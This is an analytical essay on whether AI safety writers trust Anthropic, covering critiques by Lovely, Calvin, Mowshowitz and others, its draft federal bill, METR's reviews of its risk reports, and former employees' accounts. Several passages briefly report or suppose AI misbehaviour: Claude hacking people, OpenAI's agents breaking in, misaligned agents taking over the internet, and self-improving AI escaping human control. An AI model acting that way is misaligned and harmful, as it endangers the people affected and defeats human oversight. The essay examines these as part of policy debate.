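Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a related fear, that within 5, 10 or 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. This could happen without any government handing control to AI, so Amodei's rejection of government by AI doesn't prevent it. His willingness to slow some uses of AI and keep people involved might, if Anthropic were prepared to lose business over it.

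Mowshowitz asks whether the plans of Anthropic and its rivals are functionally similar to having their own AIs take over the world for the right reasons. He accepts that Amodei's denial fits the public record, but thinks no AI company has a workable alternative. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's strategy ends in a gamble on a pivotal act, the AI that performed it would hold extraordinary power for a time, even if Amodei opposes permanent rule by AI.

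### Lovely's objection that nobody voted for this

Within hours of Amodei's post, Lovely (2026) criticized its appeal to democracy in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such a transformative technology at all. Lovely writes that Amodei has made that decision for everyone and left the public at most some input into how the technology works. This objection would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere about handover.

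Lovely's example of input is an exercise in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic decided what to do with their answers. In a podcast in February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into the constitution, but he wouldn't do this yet because legislation is so slow.

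In September, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government. He said he would, "to the right combination of governments", then backed away from handing the company over and spoke of oversight or "joint governance", which would take years to arrange. He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. That worry is sensible, but his position leaves Anthropic in charge until the right combination exists. Lovely points out that Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, long before joint governance would be ready.

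Lovely asked Amodei whether the American public, or any other, would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour, and whether any public would vote to allow RSI. Lovely is sure they wouldn't. He is probably right if the question is worded that way, though voters might answer differently if it also mentioned cures for diseases. Democracies also rarely vote on a technology before anyone builds it, and usually regulate or ban it afterwards through elected legislatures. Lovely compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who develops nuclear weapons first and is merely open to governments having a say. The comparison is awkward for both of them, because an elected government built the first atomic bombs in secret, without asking its voters.

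Amodei's second essay came out a few days after Lovely's post and partly answers the objection. If Congress passed Amodei's proposals, an agency answerable to elected politicians could stop Anthropic from training a model, which is much more than input. But development would continue unless the agency intervened, whereas Lovely wants the public to decide first whether it should continue at all.

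## Why AI safety writers trust or distrust Anthropic

Until Congress gives some agency the power to stop a training run, Anthropic decides for itself when to slow down. Much of its case therefore depends on decisions it hasn't made yet, such as whether to start the postponed training run in January. When it has to decide, a rival may be only weeks behind, shareholders will be watching, and outsiders will see only part of the evidence.

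AI safety writers have tried to predict those decisions from Anthropic's record, but they mean different things by distrust. Nate Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders aren't candid about the danger. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has questioned whether the company's conduct matches its mission. Mowshowitz credits the company with real effort but doubts that its best would be good enough.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's reply

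Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in early September in a post on X, where he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post got 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

Marcus (2026) reports in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that some people responded by attacking Coxon as an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a sceptic about near-term superintelligence, points out that Coxon had spent more than two of his three years at the two companies on a technical team at OpenAI, which leaves less than a year at Anthropic. Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction but values the post for what it reveals about thinking inside the two companies. That seems right, because Coxon can reliably report what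 his colleagues say, but his job gave him no special knowledge of when AI could kill everyone.

Amodei said in television interviews on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon's views. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei also mentioned that Coxon considered Anthropic the safest company to build the technology.

Soares, posting as So8res, objects in particular to one of that month's interviews, in which the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon disavowed almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high".

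Coxon could think Anthropic was the safest company and still think it was behaving recklessly, so Amodei may have heard the praise and missed the accusation. Coxon has since made the accusation more obvious. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

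Amodei's answer about the size of the risk is harder to excuse. In earlier interviews he had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and few people would call even 10% "not all that high". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone and he may have lowered his estimate. But Cooper's viewers learned less about his opinion than readers of the earlier interviews had. Soares calls the company's communications "slimy". One evasive answer on television is weak evidence of that, especially since Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus.

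### The leaked bill

Another complaint is that Anthropic asks for less in private than in public. In mid-October the press obtained a draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had shared with some congressional offices. Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law, in language that seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. The bill would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

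Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. The draft put them into legislative language but left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Amodei's pacing ideas, for example, were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

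Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates a perfect bill. He objects that a draft sets the starting point for bargaining, and that Anthropic was still offering this one in September, when Amodei told the industry to slow down. If a company opens with a compromise, Congress will probably end up with something weaker.

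Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing pacing rules but not for the parts Calvin disliked, because federal preemption and the power to block models were not new ideas. But the draft didn't contradict Amodei's 2025 stand against preemption, because it offered federal rules in place of the state laws it removed.

The proposals in Amodei's essay of 30 November would leave the states freer than the draft would and give the government more power over models. A generous reader would say that Anthropic listened to its critics, while a suspicious one would say that the essay is for the public and the draft shows what the company would settle for. Nobody can compare the two clause by clause until the essay's proposals become a bill.

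### Calvin's list

When Calvin criticized the bill, he listed nine things that made him wonder what Anthropic really was. Amodei replied at length on X. He thanked Calvin, wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism nearly every day, and agreed that some of the things on the list were mistakes.

| What Calvin listed | What Amodei answered |
|---|---|
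| An in-house chip team; computing deals worth $500 billion; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | This is ordinary business and began before the call for pacing |
| A new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy without the old commitments to slow or stop; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding about internal use | The company needed the flexibility |
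| A letter to Congress about hacking by Claude; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

The first answer is only partly convincing. Anthropic can't easily undo a chip deal, but it can change at any time how much computing power its researchers get for capabilities work. If it kept spending at the old rate after September, it can't defend that spending by saying it began earlier.

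Calvin's complaint about the Responsible Scaling Policy matters most for predicting what Anthropic will do. In February the company dropped a promise that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. Outsiders valued that promise because it limited Anthropic's freedom to decide under pressure, though Amodei has a point about flexibility, since a rule written for weak models can be badly designed for strong ones. The company has since delayed a training run without any rule requiring it to, so it can stop voluntarily, but whether it will do so next time now depends on its judgement at the time.

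The change also revived an older grievance among some people in AI safety, who had understood from Anthropic's early years that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Others reply that Anthropic never made such a commitment and that its admirers heard what they wanted to hear. Even if the defenders are right, the episode is a reason to rely only on the company's written commitments, and the change to the policy shows that Anthropic can rewrite those too.

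Amodei conceded most on the third group. In its letter to Congress, Anthropic said that incidents in which Claude hacked people were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a system, not as a sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei, by contrast, had treated the break-in by OpenAI's agents as a warning about misalignment. The remark about second place is in tension with the footnote in his November essay, where he acknowledges that a company can still influence its rivals when it isn't leading.

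As Mowshowitz reads him, Amodei thinks a company shouldn't aim for zero mistakes of this kind. That is reasonable, since an organisation would have to say very little to avoid ever misspeaking. But all three mistakes favoured Anthropic, by making its models look safer, its lead look necessary or its regulator weaker. Honest errors should sometimes work against the company. Perhaps some did, and Calvin had no reason to list them.

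### The risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the catastrophic risk from its current models is low, and it lets METR check parts of the argument. The checks began with a pilot in 2025, in which METR received the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and interviewed key employees.

METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. It saw another draft internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with the updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. METR promised a further review if the new public text differed from those changes in a way that affected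 its opinion.

The process can change what Anthropic publishes, but it has not removed doubts about the company's methods. By October, Mowshowitz was summarizing METR's position as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk was low.

The method matters even if the conclusion is right. Today's models may be safe mainly because they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, in which case even a poor argument would lead to the correct conclusion. Anthropic will need the same kind of argument for much stronger models, and a poor one could then lead to the wrong conclusion. METR's agreement is good evidence about the models it reviewed but much weaker evidence about the next report.

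Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, likes that the August report covers both the total risk from Anthropic's models and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. He complains that it concedes versions of his objections in several places without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, on the grounds that a cyberattack alone would not be catastrophic enough. Within weeks, Amodei was warning that a group of misaligned agents might soon be able to take over the internet, so either the report's threshold was too high or his view of the danger differed from the report's.

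### New models after the call to slow down

Anthropic kept releasing new models after Amodei called for a slowdown in September. It had released some in June, July and August, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were out by 29 September, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

None of this broke a promise, because Amodei had wanted the industry to slow down together and had committed Anthropic only to letting evaluators in. But sales pay for further training, and each release gives rivals something to beat.

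Olson, a columnist for Bloomberg, thinks that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially anything that helps AI agents build their successors. She cites the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called in 1974 on certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared the hazards. She also doubts that stopping would ruin the company, because most businesses are still struggling to use the AI they can already buy, and Anthropic could earn a great deal by helping them.

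Unlike the biologists, an AI company has customers who can quickly switch to a competitor. If it froze its models, it might do well for a year and then lose those customers to a company with better ones. Olson's proposal would be much safer commercially if OpenAI and Google joined, which is why Amodei wants a law. But the proposal still shows that Anthropic had choices in September besides racing or closing down. Altman, for instance, said that month that OpenAI would not go public this year, while Anthropic went ahead with its listing.

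Amodei's choice of words in January makes some people doubt that he would listen to them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asked readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

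Amodei exempted the many people who had thought about the risks soberly for years, so his label was not aimed at everyone who disagrees with him. Critics object that he focused on the sensational version of the pessimists' case and gave little space to the careful one, which says that methods that work on current models may fail on AI far more capable than people. Someone can think the chance of an AI takeover is 40% without thinking it inevitable or belonging to anything like a religion.

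Eight months later, Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. He can argue that he waited for the evidence, as he had told others to do. People who had asked for a slowdown earlier can object that he had come to hold the "extreme" position of 2024, and that if he needed a break-in at another company to change his mind, he may need something worse next time.

### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei answered Calvin's list with his own list of choices from the past year. He thinks those that were "commercially costly" and good for safety far outweigh the items Calvin named. He acknowledges that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each, and for several of them one is easy to think of.

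| Choice | Likely cost to Anthropic | Possible other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political goodwill, at a time when AI regulation was unpopular | Binding rivals to rules it already followed |
| Very strict filters on biology | Customers with legitimate questions that the filters block | Avoiding a scandal |
| Delaying its Mythos model | Early sales | Avoiding a bad launch |
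| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | A large market | Making its models harder to copy |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Conflict with Nvidia | Holding back foreign competitors |
| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | About $50 billion, if this means 5% of a company worth $1 trillion | Goodwill before the listing |

The list also includes the company's clash with the US Department of War, its policy framework and its long reports on its models.

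Some of Anthropic's actions are better evidence of caution than others. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed. A company that only wanted a mild law for cover would not have done that. He also says Anthropic adopted the biological filters after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help someone make a weapon, and after it had blocked possible attempts at misuse. The gift of stock may do a lot of good, but it shows generosity more than caution, since a company can give away billions and still train a dangerous model.

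Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices. He doesn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme", but he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

Even if Anthropic's sacrifices were sincere, they may reveal little about whether it would take a precaution that threatened its place at the frontier, which is the decision that worries people most. It made some of these sacrifices while growing very fast. According to Latent Space, its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion in July. It has not yet had to choose between a precaution and its place at the frontier, unless November's training delay turns out to have been such a choice.

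The embedded evaluators are stronger evidence, because they make later misconduct harder to hide. Amodei accepted them before any law required it and without waiting for other companies. METR's access in 2025 shows that the idea was not invented for the listing. The journalist Kelsey Piper has also reported from inside the company, but a reporter's visit is a weaker check, since METR's staff can read internal documents and come back with more questions.

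### Vendrov's account from inside

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic when it had about forty people. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes his experience as a junior employee between October 2022 and May 2023. He wrote most of it from memory, gave more weight to emotional moments, and warns readers not to take it as a description of what Anthropic is like.

Much of Vendrov's account supports the company's image of itself. A recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and told him that all the co-founders had done so, though he wasn't sure whether the job depended on his agreeing. After the office brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote that it set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. Vendrov also found the leaders very responsive to criticism.

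He was still unhappy. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good, but found that the company had mostly decided already. It would automate work such as customer support to earn revenue, which would help it raise money to train bigger models and do more research. He also couldn't see how its alignment methods would work on much more capable AI. His colleagues argued so persuasively that he never won an argument, and he "swallowed" his doubts. A company can welcome criticism in this way without changing course, though his colleagues may have won because they were right.

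Vendrov published a second essay on the same day. Despite its title, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) argues that the organisation is "optimized for the accumulation of power", subject to the constraint that it must be seen as the good guys, or at least as no worse than Sam Altman. In his account, the staff want to look good to themselves, to one another and to history, and the company makes "serious sacrifices" for this. He doesn't think they are pretending, and says many are wholeheartedly trying to do good. But he thinks an organisation of thousands can coordinate only on a very simple idea, and that Anthropic's idea is that it is good.

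This theory is a problem for both sides because it explains the sacrifices in Amodei's list just as well as sincere concern for safety does. The two explanations predict different behavior when a precaution is expensive and nobody would ever hear about it. They also differ if rivals become more reckless, because a company that only has to look better than Altman could then relax its own standards. Zarkesh, who left this year, described similar reasoning about competitors' safety rules.

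Vendrov's evidence for the theory is mostly his own impressions, some of them three years old. He tells the story of Anthropic's founding as a scene he imagined at a desert festival. His most concrete claim is that when he worked there, the policy team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI. That role is a form of power, and Anthropic used it when it sent its draft bill to congressional offices. But any group that wants to change the law needs some of that power, including groups that want AI development to stop.

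### Whether there is one AI safety community

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Nolan reports that the company counted members of that community among its closest allies for most of its history, but that some prominent figures broke with it in the months before the listing. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Staff already had different motives in 2022. Vendrov remembers a colleague saying at lunch that everyone was there because of existential risk, and a teammate replying that some of them just wanted to build cool things.

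Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows think it is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe this and still think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, because the first company to build dangerous AI is the first that could lose control of it. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, signed a joint protest called the MisAnthropic Statement. According to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first".

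Other members of the same community work for Anthropic, including Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who do alignment research there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a large funder of AI safety work, where he had led research on the likely impact of powerful AI, to help design Claude's character. Alexander, who works for neither side, wants careful companies to stay in the race. No single person can report what "the AI safety community" thinks of Anthropic, and anyone who claims to may know only part of it.

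Mowshowitz's October assessment explains some of the split. He credits Anthropic with bold stands, an unusual governance structure and a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate, and finds other things it does "deeply disappointing". He concludes that people's opinion of the company depends on which of these they care about most and what they think would be sufficient. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in Calvin's and Amodei's lists and still disagree about whether to trust Anthropic.

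The writers also have different evidence. Current employees can see how the company makes its decisions, but they have signed confidentiality agreements and often own shares. Outside critics can write what they like but know much less, and some have worked for competitors. Former employees such as Coxon and Vendrov get a lot of attention because they have worked at the company and no longer answer to it, but neither was there when Anthropic decided to delay its training run.
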